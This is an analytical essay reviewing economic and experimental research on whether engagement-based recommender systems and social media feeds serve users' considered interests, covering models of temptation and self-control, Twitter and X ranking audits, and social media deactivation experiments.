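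Research with data from the travel site Expedia suggests that ranking products for the site's own benefit may do customers fairly little harm. Greminger (2022) found that rankings that maximise revenue can also raise consumer welfare, and that they fall only a little short of the ranking that would be best for consumers. Compiani and colleagues, in *Online Search and Optimal Product Rankings*, built a ranking to maximise consumer surplus by promoting "diamonds in the rough", products that are better than they look on the results page. By their estimate, it would have beaten Expedia's own ranking on both revenue and surplus. This supports the view that the two interests mostly coincide, but it also means that Expedia was serving both less well than it could have, which looks more like a problem of measurement than a fair trade between them.

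Personalisation may also raise prices. When a list puts the product that best fits each customer first, a price cut does less to move a product up the list, so sellers have less reason to make one. *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing* models sellers who use software to set their prices, and finds that unpersonalised rankings lead to significantly lower prices and greater consumer welfare than personalised ones. An experiment that personalises the list for only some of a shop's customers could miss this effect, because sellers may charge both groups the same price.

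### Facebook's experiment with fewer notifications

Users don't buy the items in a feed, so it is harder to put a monetary value on what they gain from it. But feed operators can test the fair-trade argument's claim that treating users well is profitable in the long run.

For more than a year, Facebook ran an experiment in which it sent users only relevant notifications. At first these users spent less time on Facebook than the control group, but after a year they spent more, according to Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, who cite an account by Meta's analytics team. If Facebook had stopped the test during the decline, the change would have looked like a failure. Perhaps people learn to ignore an app that often interrupts them for no good reason, and pay attention again once its notifications are useful. The paper gives only the direction of the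 effects, so the eventual gain may have been small.

Engineers at Meta (2022) reported a related result from Instagram, where a new model selected notifications by how much they would change what a person did, rather than by how likely the person was to click, as an earlier model had. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. The change spared people who would have opened the app anyway. However, a notification makes the most difference to someone who would otherwise have stayed away, and some of those people may have been staying away on purpose. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that sending a more varied mix of notifications reduced their number and raised engagement rates. This is weaker evidence that users were happier, because a rate tends to rise whenever a company drops the messages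 people were least likely to open.

Experiments on low-quality content have produced the same kind of reversal as Facebook's notifications. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months, it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook ran the opposite experiment, removing some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users. The terms against clickbait and pages built to carry ads mattered most. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active.

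However, reversals like these are rare. Sigerson and colleagues based their paper on a workshop with 26 people from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants did not consider reversals a common problem, and thought the published literature exaggerates them because reversals make interesting stories. Researchers at Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, two weeks of data led to the same decision as two months of data in 95% of cases.

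Platforms seldom see a change raise use in the first fortnight and lower it later, but this does not clearly support either view. If exploitative designs were common and regularly drove people away, many changes would show this pattern. So either few changes exploit users, or the users they exploit mostly stay. The fair-trade view predicts the first, but the second would remove its main safeguard, which is that people leave. It also matters where the exceptions occur. The workshop named changes to content quality as one of the areas where reversals are more likely, and clicks are a poor guide to what someone wanted in that area.

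All of these experiments measured use, so they don't show whether people were glad of the extra time they eventually spent. They do show that an operator with no concern for its users would sometimes do better by annoying them less, if it ran its tests long enough to see the benefit. Most operators don't run tests that long; a typical one lasts two weeks or less.

### What a rational user can lose

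Economic theory offers a different defence of recommenders, which doesn't depend on how patient operators are. It comes from Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's "Bayesian Persuasion" (2011), a paper about how much a sender can influence a receiver's decision just by choosing what information to provide. In the paper's example, a prosecutor is the sender and a judge is the receiver. Here the recommender is the sender and the user is the receiver.

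The sender commits in advance to a policy, which is a rule for what to report in each case, and the receiver knows the policy. She then updates her beliefs correctly on whatever she hears and does what is best for her. Under these conditions information can't make her worse off on average:

average over recommendations of (her best expected payoff given that recommendation) ≥ her best expected payoff with no recommendation.

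This holds because she can always ignore the recommendations and do what she would have done without the system, which gives her exactly the payoff on the right. She does something else only when a recommendation gives her enough information to make that choice at least as good. So her average payoff can't fall, even if the sender doesn't care about her at all.

Suppose 30% of the items in a catalogue are good for a user and she can't tell which. She cares only about being right, which means watching a good item or skipping a bad one. The operator just wants her to watch. With no recommendations, she would skip everything and be right 70% of the time.

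An honest system would recommend only the good items, and she would always be right. But she would watch just 30% of the catalogue. The operator can do better by adding bad items to the recommendations, up to the point at which she would stop following them. She will follow as long as at least half of what it recommends is good, so for every 30 good items the system can add 30 bad ones. (At exactly half she is indifferent, and the theory assumes that she follows. In practice the system could add 29.)

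| Policy | Share of items recommended | Share of recommendations that are good | How often the user is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0% | – | 70% |
| Honest | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Best for the operator | 60% | 50% | 70% |

Under the third policy, she is right about the 30 good items she watches and the 40 bad ones she skips, and wrong about the 30 bad ones she watches. She is right 70% of the time, the same as if she had ignored the system.

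Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a general way to find the sender's best result. They plot the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief, which here is the probability she assigns to an item being good. The operator gets 0 when that belief is below one half and 1 otherwise. They then draw the lowest curve that never dips below this payoff and never bends upwards. Here the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of one half, then stays flat. Its height at the user's starting belief of 0.3 is 0.6, so no policy can get her to watch more than 60% of the items.

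The user is no better or worse off than she would be without a recommender. The system's information could have raised her accuracy by 30 points, but the operator used all of that value to get extra viewing. Whether we should call this adversarial depends on the comparison, as it did with the two clips, because she is still 30 points worse off than she would be with an honest recommender. The theorem therefore supports a weaker claim than most defenders make. It shows that the recommender doesn't harm a rational and informed user, but not that it benefits her.

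### When the guarantee fails

Real users often don't know the policy. Suppose our user believes that at least half of the recommendations are good, but the system recommends 80 of every 100 items, 30 of them good and 50 bad. If she follows it, she is right about the 30 good items and the 20 bad ones it leaves out. That makes her right 50% of the time, compared with 70% if she ignored the system.

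She can protect herself without reading any code if she notices that only three in eight of the suggestions turn out well. With songs or comedy clips she would probably notice within a few weeks, but with a health claim or a news story she may never find out. A track record is also an average, and a system could be reliable at lunchtime and poor at midnight. The policy itself may change faster than anyone could learn it, as when Facebook changed its ranking two or three times a week. *On Stackelberg Signaling and its Impact on Receiver's Trust* (2020) studies a version of the problem in which the recommender and the user start with different beliefs about what each choice is worth. In that setting the system may present manipulated information, and the user's trust may fall when she discovers what her choices were worth.

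Knowing the policy doesn't help a user who can't act on what she knows. In the earlier example, the system recommends 60 items in every hundred. If the app now starts the other 40 automatically, she may know that they are all bad and mean to stop each one, but still let a quarter of them run. The operator then gets 70% of items watched instead of 60%. She is right about the 30 good items and only 30 of the 40 that start automatically, so her accuracy falls to 60%, ten points below what she would get by ignoring the app. Nobody has deceived her, but the proof assumed that she could do what she would have done without the system, and the automatic start makes that harder.

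Researchers have tried to measure how much of this loss occurs in practice through experiments in which people leave a platform. A user who foresees the problem can delete the app, which can count as leaving under the fair-trade view, but she then loses the good recommendations as well.

The guarantee also does not specify how good her alternatives are. Suppose a rival offers suggestions that would make her right 85% of the time. To keep her, the first system must match that accuracy by adding at most 15 bad items to the 30 good ones. Each further percentage point of accuracy from the rival removes one more bad recommendation per hundred. Without a rival, the operator can again add 30 bad items. Even the small effort of opening the app gives her some protection, because she has no reason to open it if she gains nothing from it.

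This is why it matters whether people can leave in practice. A shopper who dislikes one site's list can check another in a minute. Someone whose friends all post on one network can't take them with her, so a rival with better ranking may still be worse for her. Even when people can leave, competition protects them only if they choose the system that serves them better rather than the app that is hardest to put down.

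## The view that the fault lies in what is measured

People stay longer on an app when it is worth using, but also when it is hard to put down. An operator that judges its app by time spent could therefore fail its users even if it wanted to please them. Those who blame measurement think this explains much of the regret people feel about their feeds, and that better motives alone wouldn't prevent it.

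Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such an operator to someone giving a party. A guest finishes a bowl of potato chips, and the host kindly refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or she may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away, and will now eat the refill too. The host can't tell which from the empty bowl. The host can refill an empty salad bowl with more confidence, because few people eat salad against their better judgement.

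### One user, two decision-makers

Kleinberg and colleagues build a model in which each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever has just been on the screen. The deliberate self looks ahead, and only its preferences count as what the user really wants. (They call these "system 1" and "system 2", but they don't rely on the psychological theory those names come from.) The user meets a stream of items, which three numbers describe:

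- *v* is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while it still wants more.
- *q*, the span, is the probability after each item that the deliberate self still wants more.
- *p*, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self.

A fourth number, *W*, is what the time spent on one item would have been worth elsewhere. A visit then goes like this:

1. Before opening the app, the deliberate self works out whether a visit is worthwhile on average, allowing for the time it expects to lose to the impulsive self. If not, the user stays away.
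2. She watches an item. If it hooks the impulsive self, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave.
3. If it doesn't, the deliberate self decides. It continues if it still wants more and leaves if it has had enough.
4. Once the deliberate self has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it and cost *W* each. It can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self.

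So each visit has a wanted stretch, sometimes followed by an unwanted one. The wanted stretch averages 1/(1 − *q*) items, each with a net value of *v* − *W*. The unwanted stretch averages *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each with a net cost of *W*. Adding them up gives

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

The operator can observe session length but not utility. If *p* is zero and the items are worth watching, a longer span raises both session length and utility, so the operator can safely treat long sessions as a sign of happy users. Raising *p* also makes sessions longer but lowers utility.

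### Two catalogues

Suppose an operator can fill a feed with short music lessons or with clips of people arguing. The numbers here are invented. *W*, the value of what the user would otherwise have done with the time, is 1, so an item worth 2 is worth twice that.

| | Lessons | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a wanted clip (*v*) | 2 | 2.25 |
| Span (*q*) | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Moreishness (*p*) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
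| Wanted clips per visit | 5 | 4 |
| Unwanted clips per visit | 0.25 | 4 |
| Session length | 5.25 | 8 |
| Utility | 5 − 0.25 = 4.75 | 5 − 4 = 1 |

Both catalogues give the user 5 points of net value while she still wants to watch. With the lessons she then stops, but with the arguments she watches another four clips. An operator that tested one against the other would find that the arguments made sessions 52% longer, and would choose them in the belief that she liked them more. By the definition used so far, choosing the arguments over the lessons is adversarial even though the operator meant well, because the operator gains viewing and the user loses 3.75 points.

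Suppose the operator makes the arguments even more moreish. As *p* rises from 0.8 to 0.83, the average session grows from 8 clips to almost 9, and utility falls nearly to zero. Just beyond that, the user's deliberate self decides that visits aren't worth it, and she deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, session length peaks exactly where utility reaches zero. The operator therefore sees engagement climb steadily until its keenest users quit "cold turkey".

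A user in this model never does worse on average than she would by staying away, because she foresees how long she will be stuck. Real people may not foresee this. If the true moreishness were 0.9 and a user believed it was 0.8, she would keep visiting, watch nine unwanted clips each time and lose 4 points per visit.

The verdict also depends on giving no weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment. If each unwanted clip gave her idle pleasure worth 1 point, that would exactly offset the value of the time she spent on it, and both catalogues would score 5. Kleinberg and colleagues assume the deliberate self's standard, which their mathematics can't justify.

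Mixing the catalogues does less harm than one might expect. They show that a random mixture behaves like a single catalogue with the averages of *p*, *q* and *v*. A half-and-half feed therefore has a moreishness of 0.5, which produces sessions of 5.4 clips and a utility of 4, well above the midpoint of the two catalogues' utilities, 4.75 and 1. The unwanted part of a session lasts only while every clip hooks her, and a lesson usually ends it. An operator that maximises session length would still remove the lessons.

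### When a longer session is a good sign

Moreish content can be good for the user. Suppose that more gripping clips are also better ones, so that *v* is 1.5 + *p*, and that the span is 0.75. With no moreishness, the user watches 4 clips and gets 2 points of utility. At *p* = 0.5 she watches 5 clips and gets 3 points, which is the best she can do. Beyond that, sessions keep growing, which benefits the operator, but her utility falls, and it has reached zero by the time she is watching more than nine clips. An operator that had seen engagement and satisfaction rise together for a year could be misled into making its content still more moreish.

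Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the longest sessions and the happiest users come from different content, the engaging content must either be more moreish or have a longer span but less value per item. The second can happen even when users don't act on impulse. Suppose someone wants to learn to tile a bathroom, and a course of five videos worth 2 points each would teach her. Subtracting 1 point per video for her time leaves a net gain of 5. If the maker stretches the course to ten videos worth 1.4 points each, she is right to watch them all, since she needs all ten to finish the bathroom, but she watches twice as much and her net gain falls to 4.

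They also show that maximising engagement is nearly harmless if no item is very moreish and all items have roughly the same value. For instance, if moreishness never exceeds 0.05, values stay within 0.05 of 2, and the best feed would hold the user for five items, she loses at most about 0.6 points out of roughly 5. Some catalogues may meet these conditions. A library of audiobooks probably comes closer than a feed of celebrity gossip, though nobody has measured *p* for either.

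Within a single feed, long sessions may be the best or the worst. Past a certain length, longer sessions are better if the span exceeds the moreishness, as with the lessons, because they mostly reflect an unusually large appetite. They are worse if the moreishness exceeds the span, as with the arguments. An operator could find out which case applies by asking people how they felt after sessions of different lengths.

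### Temptation and the next best thing to do

In the model of two selves, the user's problem is leaving. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, study which item she picks, and what she would do if she picked none. They give each item two scores for each user. *Enrichment* is the value she gets from consuming the item, and *temptation* is its immediate pull. She picks whichever available option has the highest

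choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how far enrichment guides her choices. The options include something outside the app. Anwar and colleagues use gambling and exam revision as examples of outside options, and the scores below, with λ at 0.25, are made up to fit them.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
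| Revising for an exam (outside) | 8 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Recorded lecture | 6 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Cat video | 2 | 8 | 6.50 |
| Online gambling (outside) | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |

If the student would otherwise gamble, recommending the lecture does her no good, because she finds gambling more tempting. The best recommendation is the science show, which is tempting enough to keep her from gambling and gives her 5 points of enrichment. If she would otherwise revise, the science show leaves her 3 points worse off, so the operator should recommend the dull lecture, which she will ignore in favour of her notes. The best recommendation therefore depends on what else she might be doing, which the app's own records barely show.

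This also explains why an operator can't simply recommend whatever is most worthwhile. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher watched it only when on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

An additional recommendation can do harm too. If the app shows our would-be gambler the cat video beside the science show, she picks the cat video and gets 2 points of enrichment instead of 5. In standard models of choice, an extra option can't hurt because people can ignore it. Kleinberg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion to the cat video example in an extension of their model. If each thumbnail has a 5% chance of hooking the impulsive self, a screen of twelve has a 46% chance of doing so. Choosing the number of thumbnails by engagement will tend to produce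 too many, although Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case where it produces too few.

Anwar and colleagues tested a recommender that takes temptation and outside options into account, using 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. It gave users more enrichment than recommenders based on clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. When the outside options were tempting but poor, the click-based recommender beat the ratings-based one because it kept people away from something worse. So replacing clicks with a more considered measure can backfire if people ignore the resulting recommendations. A further simulation used real film ratings from the MovieLens website, but Anwar and colleagues had to generate the clicks and assumed that temptation doesn't affect ratings. These tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they don't measure how tempted real users are.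 The model also fits services like YouTube and Netflix better than social feeds, where people take in a post almost as soon as they see it.

### What a click leaves out even for a consistent user

Behaviour can be a misleading measure of value even when people always choose what is best for them. A click shows that someone preferred an item to the alternatives, but not by how much.

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, imagine a service that shows two items at a time. Popular items are worth about 1 to everyone. Suppose niche items are worth 19 to one user in twenty and −1 to the rest, and doing something else is worth 0, with some random variation around all these values. When both items are popular, a user picks one 84% of the time. If the service swaps one of them for a niche item, fans pick something almost every time, and everyone else does so 76%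 of the time. The swap is worth about 17 points to a fan, but the service records only a 16-percentage-point rise in her chance of clicking. The smaller drops in clicks among the other nineteen users outweigh that rise. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, an operator that maximises engagement should never show niche items.

The operator could instead show both kinds at first, then drop the niche items for anyone whose choices suggest that she isn't a fan. For an operator that cares only about the current visit, this lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises users' utility by 29%. For an operator that values each visit at 99% of the one before, it lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53%. In this setting the operator gains almost nothing by serving its users badly, and does so only because it measures success by clicks.

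A measure that covers only part of what matters can also look good for a while. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) describes a feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of interactions, diversity and the well-being of the community. The feed's total value is the sum of its scores on the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100 because attention and screen space are limited. The best feed scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the designer measures only revenue and quality, the system pushes each of them to about 7 and lets the other two fall to zero, for a total of about 14. A feed that starts with high diversity and well-being improves at first, because its revenue and quality were too low, but later gets worse while the measured score is still rising.

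### Why more data of the same kind doesn't help

Operators have enormous amounts of behavioural data, and collecting more would not solve the problem. More data reduces random error, but the error here is the same in every observation.

The model of two selves makes this precise. If wanted clips are worth 5 each, a user with a span of 0.8 and a moreishness of 0.2 wants 5 clips on average and then watches 0.25 more. A user with a span of 0.2 and a moreishness of 0.8 wants 1.25 clips on average and then watches 4 more. Both average 5.25 clips per visit, but the first user's utility is 19.75 per visit and the second's is 1. Swapping span and moreishness leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, so the two users can't be told apart by session length, however many sessions are recorded.

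A more general result shows that richer behavioural data can't solve this problem. According to a review, *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, Mindermann and Armstrong showed that nobody can infer a person's goals from behaviour alone without knowing how rational the person is, even with a full description of how she would respond in every possible situation. Someone who watches arguments until one in the morning may want to do that and be acting rationally, or she may want to sleep and be bad at acting on that wish. Both accounts fit everything she does, and preferring the simpler one doesn't settle which is right. The operator can still infer her goals, but only by adding an assumption about how people go wrong or some other kind of evidence.

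The records may also over-represent impulsive behaviour. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that impulsive responses are quicker, more frequent and more alike from one person to the next than considered ones. This makes them easier to predict, so a system that learns to predict behaviour will learn mostly about them. The argument is plausible, but Lerman offers no new data on the size of the effect. She also traces political polarisation and distress among teenagers to the same cause, which is a much bigger claim, and she acknowledges that researchers still dispute how much social media harms mental health.

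Ranking also affects the data used for later rankings. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes, people chose songs by unknown artists from a list ordered by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, and a song's popularity varied widely between identical runs of the experiment. Quality poorly predicted which songs succeeded. Collecting more downloads from such a list would mostly have reinforced early differences that arose by chance.

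Users could try to correct what the system learns about them by refusing items they wish they didn't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out what this would take. In his model the deliberate self decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive self decides how long to stay. The user in the earlier example would stay 9 minutes with the arguments and 4 with the guitar lesson. As long as she starts the arguments more than four times in nine, they bring the operator more minutes than the lesson, so the system keeps showing them. To change that she has to refuse them more often, and each time she gives up whatever small pleasure they would have given her. This is worthwhile only if she cares enough about future recommendations. Shirali finds a critical degree of foresight, below which users end up serving the system's objective.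 This threshold can be high, and other users who really do like arguments make it harder for her to stand out. A small button that takes a click and gives no reward would lower the threshold considerably, since pressing it signals real dislike.

### Would a profitable operator fix its measure?

This view assumes that the operator wants to please its users. Critics who think the conflict is inherent reply that a bad measure can be very profitable. If advertisers pay by the clip, the arguments earn 52% more per visit than the lessons, so an operator that learned the true utilities would have a reason not to disclose them. On this account, the error has survived because it is profitable, and nobody will want the researchers' correction.

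The usual answer is that badly served users eventually leave. In the model of two selves, the deliberate self decides whether to visit, and the impulsive self controls how long the visit lasts. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that operators count visitors as well as measure how long they stay. Suppose that the value of people's time elsewhere, *W*, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. The 95% of people with a *W* below about 1.9 will visit the lessons, but only the 56% with a *W* below 1.125 will visit the arguments. Averaged over everyone, including those who don't visit, the lessons get 5 clips watched per person and the arguments get 4.5. An operator that looked only at visitors' sessions would pick the arguments and make less money as a result.

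This answer works only if enough people have something better to do. If nobody's time were worth more than 1.1 elsewhere, everyone would keep visiting either catalogue, and the arguments would come out ahead by the full 52%. It also needs visits to be deliberate. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a clip embedded in another site or sent by a friend can start a session the user didn't deliberately choose, and habit presumably does the same. Finally, the operator has to wait long enough to notice who has left. Besbes and colleagues find that a patient operator loses almost nothing by serving users well, but they assume the operator is patient, and most platform tests are short. The long experiments on notifications and clickbait suggest that retention has a real effect in some cases, but nobody has shown that it is usually strong enough to outweigh the extra minutes.

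Operators have known about the problem for some time. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) warned of a potentially large gap between engagement and value, and tried a method of estimating value on millions of Twitter users. Belli worked at Twitter, but the company's 2023 formula still scored posts by users' predicted actions.

### Where the three views part

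Both the view that the conflict is built in and the view that the measure is at fault predict that feeds will hold people longer than they would like. They differ on whether the operator's motives are needed to explain this. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a well-meaning outsider who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank someone's feed by that person's past activity would make the same mistake as the platform. So would a public broadcaster that ranked its programmes by watch time. Even if profit is a large part of the problem, they argue, regulators need a model of how users behave to decide which practices to restrict.

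Those who think recommenders mostly serve their users hold the fair-trade view, on which a person who keeps watching shows that the feed is worth her time. In the model of two selves, only her decision to open the app shows that, and it shows only that a visit is better on average than her alternatives. The feed of arguments meets that standard, although the lessons would have served her far better.

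Both explanations can also be true of the same company. Facebook's weight on angry reactions looks like a bad measure, but it is harder to blame a bad measure for the limit that engagement placed on Stepanov's proposal, because staff had already told managers what was wrong with the score. A better measure helps users only if the operator is willing to act on it when it conflicts with the old one.

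## Do people get what they would choose on reflection?

Researchers have tested how often an operator's engagement score conflicts with its users' considered judgement, for single posts, for hours of use and for whole services. The results look very different, but they don't necessarily contradict each other, because someone can be content with nearly every post in her feed and still wish she had stopped an hour earlier, or that none of her friends used the app at all.

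### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

The most direct test using individual posts took place on Twitter in February 2023. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that hid the page while it collected the first ten posts selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts each person followed. Participants then viewed both sets, mixed in random order, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like each one.

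Overall, participants preferred the ranked posts by 0.06 standard deviations. Among posts they classed as political or social, the ranked ones did worse by 0.18 standard deviations. Both differences are small. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) gives the answers as percentages, which are easier to picture.

| Did the user want posts like this? | All posts, newest first | All posts, ranked | Political posts, newest first | Political posts, ranked |
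|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 62.6% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Indifferent | 24.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| No | 13.4% | 13.3% | 16.2% | 22.0% |

About 13 posts in every hundred were unwanted in both the ranked and chronological feeds, so ranking didn't raise the overall share. Among political posts, however, ranking added nearly six unwanted posts per hundred. Since the two feeds contained similar numbers of political posts, ranking must have reduced the share of unwanted posts among the rest. People who think recommenders mostly serve their users can fairly cite that reduction, but not the results for political posts.

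In Twitter's ranked feed, 62% of political posts expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 44% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 37%. The political posts in the ranked feed also left participants feeling worse about their political opponents.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend longer on the site with the ranked feed. So the operator gained from its ranking, while users got political posts they wanted less. This resembles an adversarial interaction, but the extra time came from the ranked feed as a whole, including posts people liked. The audit didn't measure whether the angry political posts contributed to it.

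The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured only what was at the top of their feeds on particular days. Those days were also unusual, in that Elon Musk's posts appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones. The newsletter Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had changed its code to boost its owner's posts, which Musk denied. If the allegation was true, some of what participants disliked may have had little to do with optimising for engagement.

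Chronological order is a weak baseline because it ignores what people want. Milli and colleagues therefore also ranked each person's twenty or so posts by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. These posts were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's feed, and they made readers happier. The analysis was exploratory and used a tiny pool of posts, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. But it suggests that Twitter could have served people better, even where its ranking beat chronological order.

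### Posts that clash with people's values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) approaches the problem through what people say they care about. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported their own priorities among 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and societal security. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed, and the researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to be promoted in the ranked feed.

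They compared the results with each person's priorities using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are in opposite orders. The values in posts from followed accounts matched people's own fairly well (0.30), but the values that the ranking promoted had a slight negative correlation with them (−0.15).

The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication with a preregistered analysis, the figure was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04), so there is little sign of a mismatch for Republicans.

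Replies may be the reason. Democrats and Republicans both mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, presumably because people often reply in order to argue. A formula that counts a reply as many likes will then show them more posts to argue with. This supports the view that the fault lies in what operators measure, but the explanation is still a conjecture. The engagement data contained 961 labelled actions from 149 people, and if replies made up 6.8% of them, as they did of engagement overall, there were only about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say their explanation needs a causal test.

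A mismatch between a feed and a person's values is also weaker evidence than her saying she doesn't want a post, because someone can value kindness most and still enjoy football gossip. The estimates of what X promotes come from a regression over the whole sample, so they don't show how well the feed fits any one person. Participants thought the feed mildly favoured their own values, with correlations of 0.03 for Democrats and 0.16 for Republicans. They may not have noticed the mismatch, or they may have been getting something from the feed that a list of values leaves out.

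### Videos that people regret

In 2021 the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published research called "YouTube Regrets". Volunteers used a browser extension to report videos they regretted watching. YouTube had recommended 71% of the videos they reported.

The 71% figure is the share of regretted videos that were recommendations, not the share of recommendations that people regret. If recommendations also made up 71% of everything the volunteers watched, a recommended video was no more likely to be reported than any other.

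We can't calculate a rate from the number of reports either without knowing how many videos the volunteers watched. A thousand reports would be 1% of viewing if they had watched 100,000 videos, and 0.01% if they had watched ten million. Even with the right total, the rate would apply only to people who install software for reporting regrets, who probably have more to report than most, and it would miss any regrets they didn't report. The reports can still show what kinds of video people regret and reveal problems that an average would hide.

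### How much of the time people spend is time they want to spend

Someone who enjoys each clip may still not want to watch forty of them. Surveys about single posts can't detect this, so in *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied how much time people spent on apps. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

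The researchers offered a random group of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people cut their use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others did, which suggests that use is partly a habit. In a separate random draw, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app, without paying them to use it. Access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day.

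The limits are important to the argument because someone with perfect self-control would have no use for them. If she wanted to stop after half an hour, she would simply stop. In simplified form, the researchers get from these results to a share of use like this:

1. The payment shows how people respond to a price. A price of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day.
2. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes. In proportion, a price of about $1 an hour would have done the same (2.50 × 22/56 = 0.98). So in the moment, people act as if an hour on these apps were worth about a dollar more than they think it is on reflection.
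3. Habit enlarges the effect over time. About a third of the paid group's reduction carried over into the next three weeks (19/56). If a permanent reduction builds up in the same way, 22 minutes grows to about 33, which is 22/(1 − 19/56).
4. People are partly unaware of their self-control problems, so they set their limits too loosely. The limits therefore reveal only part of the temptation.

Allcott and colleagues fitted a model that includes both habit and temptation, then calculated how much people would use the apps without the temptation. They concluded that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. For someone who spends two hours a day on these apps, that is about 37 minutes. In a policy brief published by Brookings (2026), the same economists put the share at about a third, but that figure comes from the same experiment, so it isn't a replication.

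In the invented example of the two catalogues, about 5% of the clips people watched were unwanted when the feed showed lessons, and 50% when it showed arguments. An estimate of 31% would put real apps well inside that range, though the comparison is loose because the 31% includes the effect of habit, which the example left out.

The 31% estimate covers everything that makes a phone hard to put down, including messages from friends, notifications and boredom. The experiment didn't change anyone's feed, so it can't separate the effect of recommender systems from that of the other causes. The figure is at best a rough upper limit on the share of people's use that recommenders cause by exploiting weak self-control.

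The true share is smaller than this figure if participants set their limits partly to please the researchers. They had also volunteered for a study of phone use that took place early in the pandemic, when many people had little else to do. But the app recorded what they did, so this evidence is better than a survey in which people say they would like to use their phones less. Participants also reported being less likely to lose sleep, or to use their phones to procrastinate or distract themselves from anxiety, according to *Hooked on your smartphone?*, a summary from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR.

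### What happens when people leave

Some experiments compare people who stop using a platform with people who keep using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, and several weeks after the experiment they were still using Facebook over a fifth less than the control group.

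In 2025, Allcott and a larger team reported on much bigger experiments, run before the 2020 election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only one week. For Instagram the improvement was 0.04. If well-being follows a bell curve, an improvement of 0.06 would move the median person past about two in every 100 people.

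The participants in the 2020 study nevertheless asked a high price to give up Facebook for four weeks, with a median of about $100. One explanation is that people overrate the service while they are using it. The price they asked fell after a month away, which supports this. But people may also want more from a service than a good mood. Those who left Facebook knew less about the news, and someone might reasonably accept feeling slightly worse in order to keep up with politics or her cousins. A gain in well-being is therefore evidence, but not conclusive evidence, about what a person would choose on reflection.

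A chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) concludes that social media platforms make many users more anxious and depressed. Some people could be seriously harmed even though the average effects in these experiments are small, but those averages give no reason to think that most users would feel very different after leaving.

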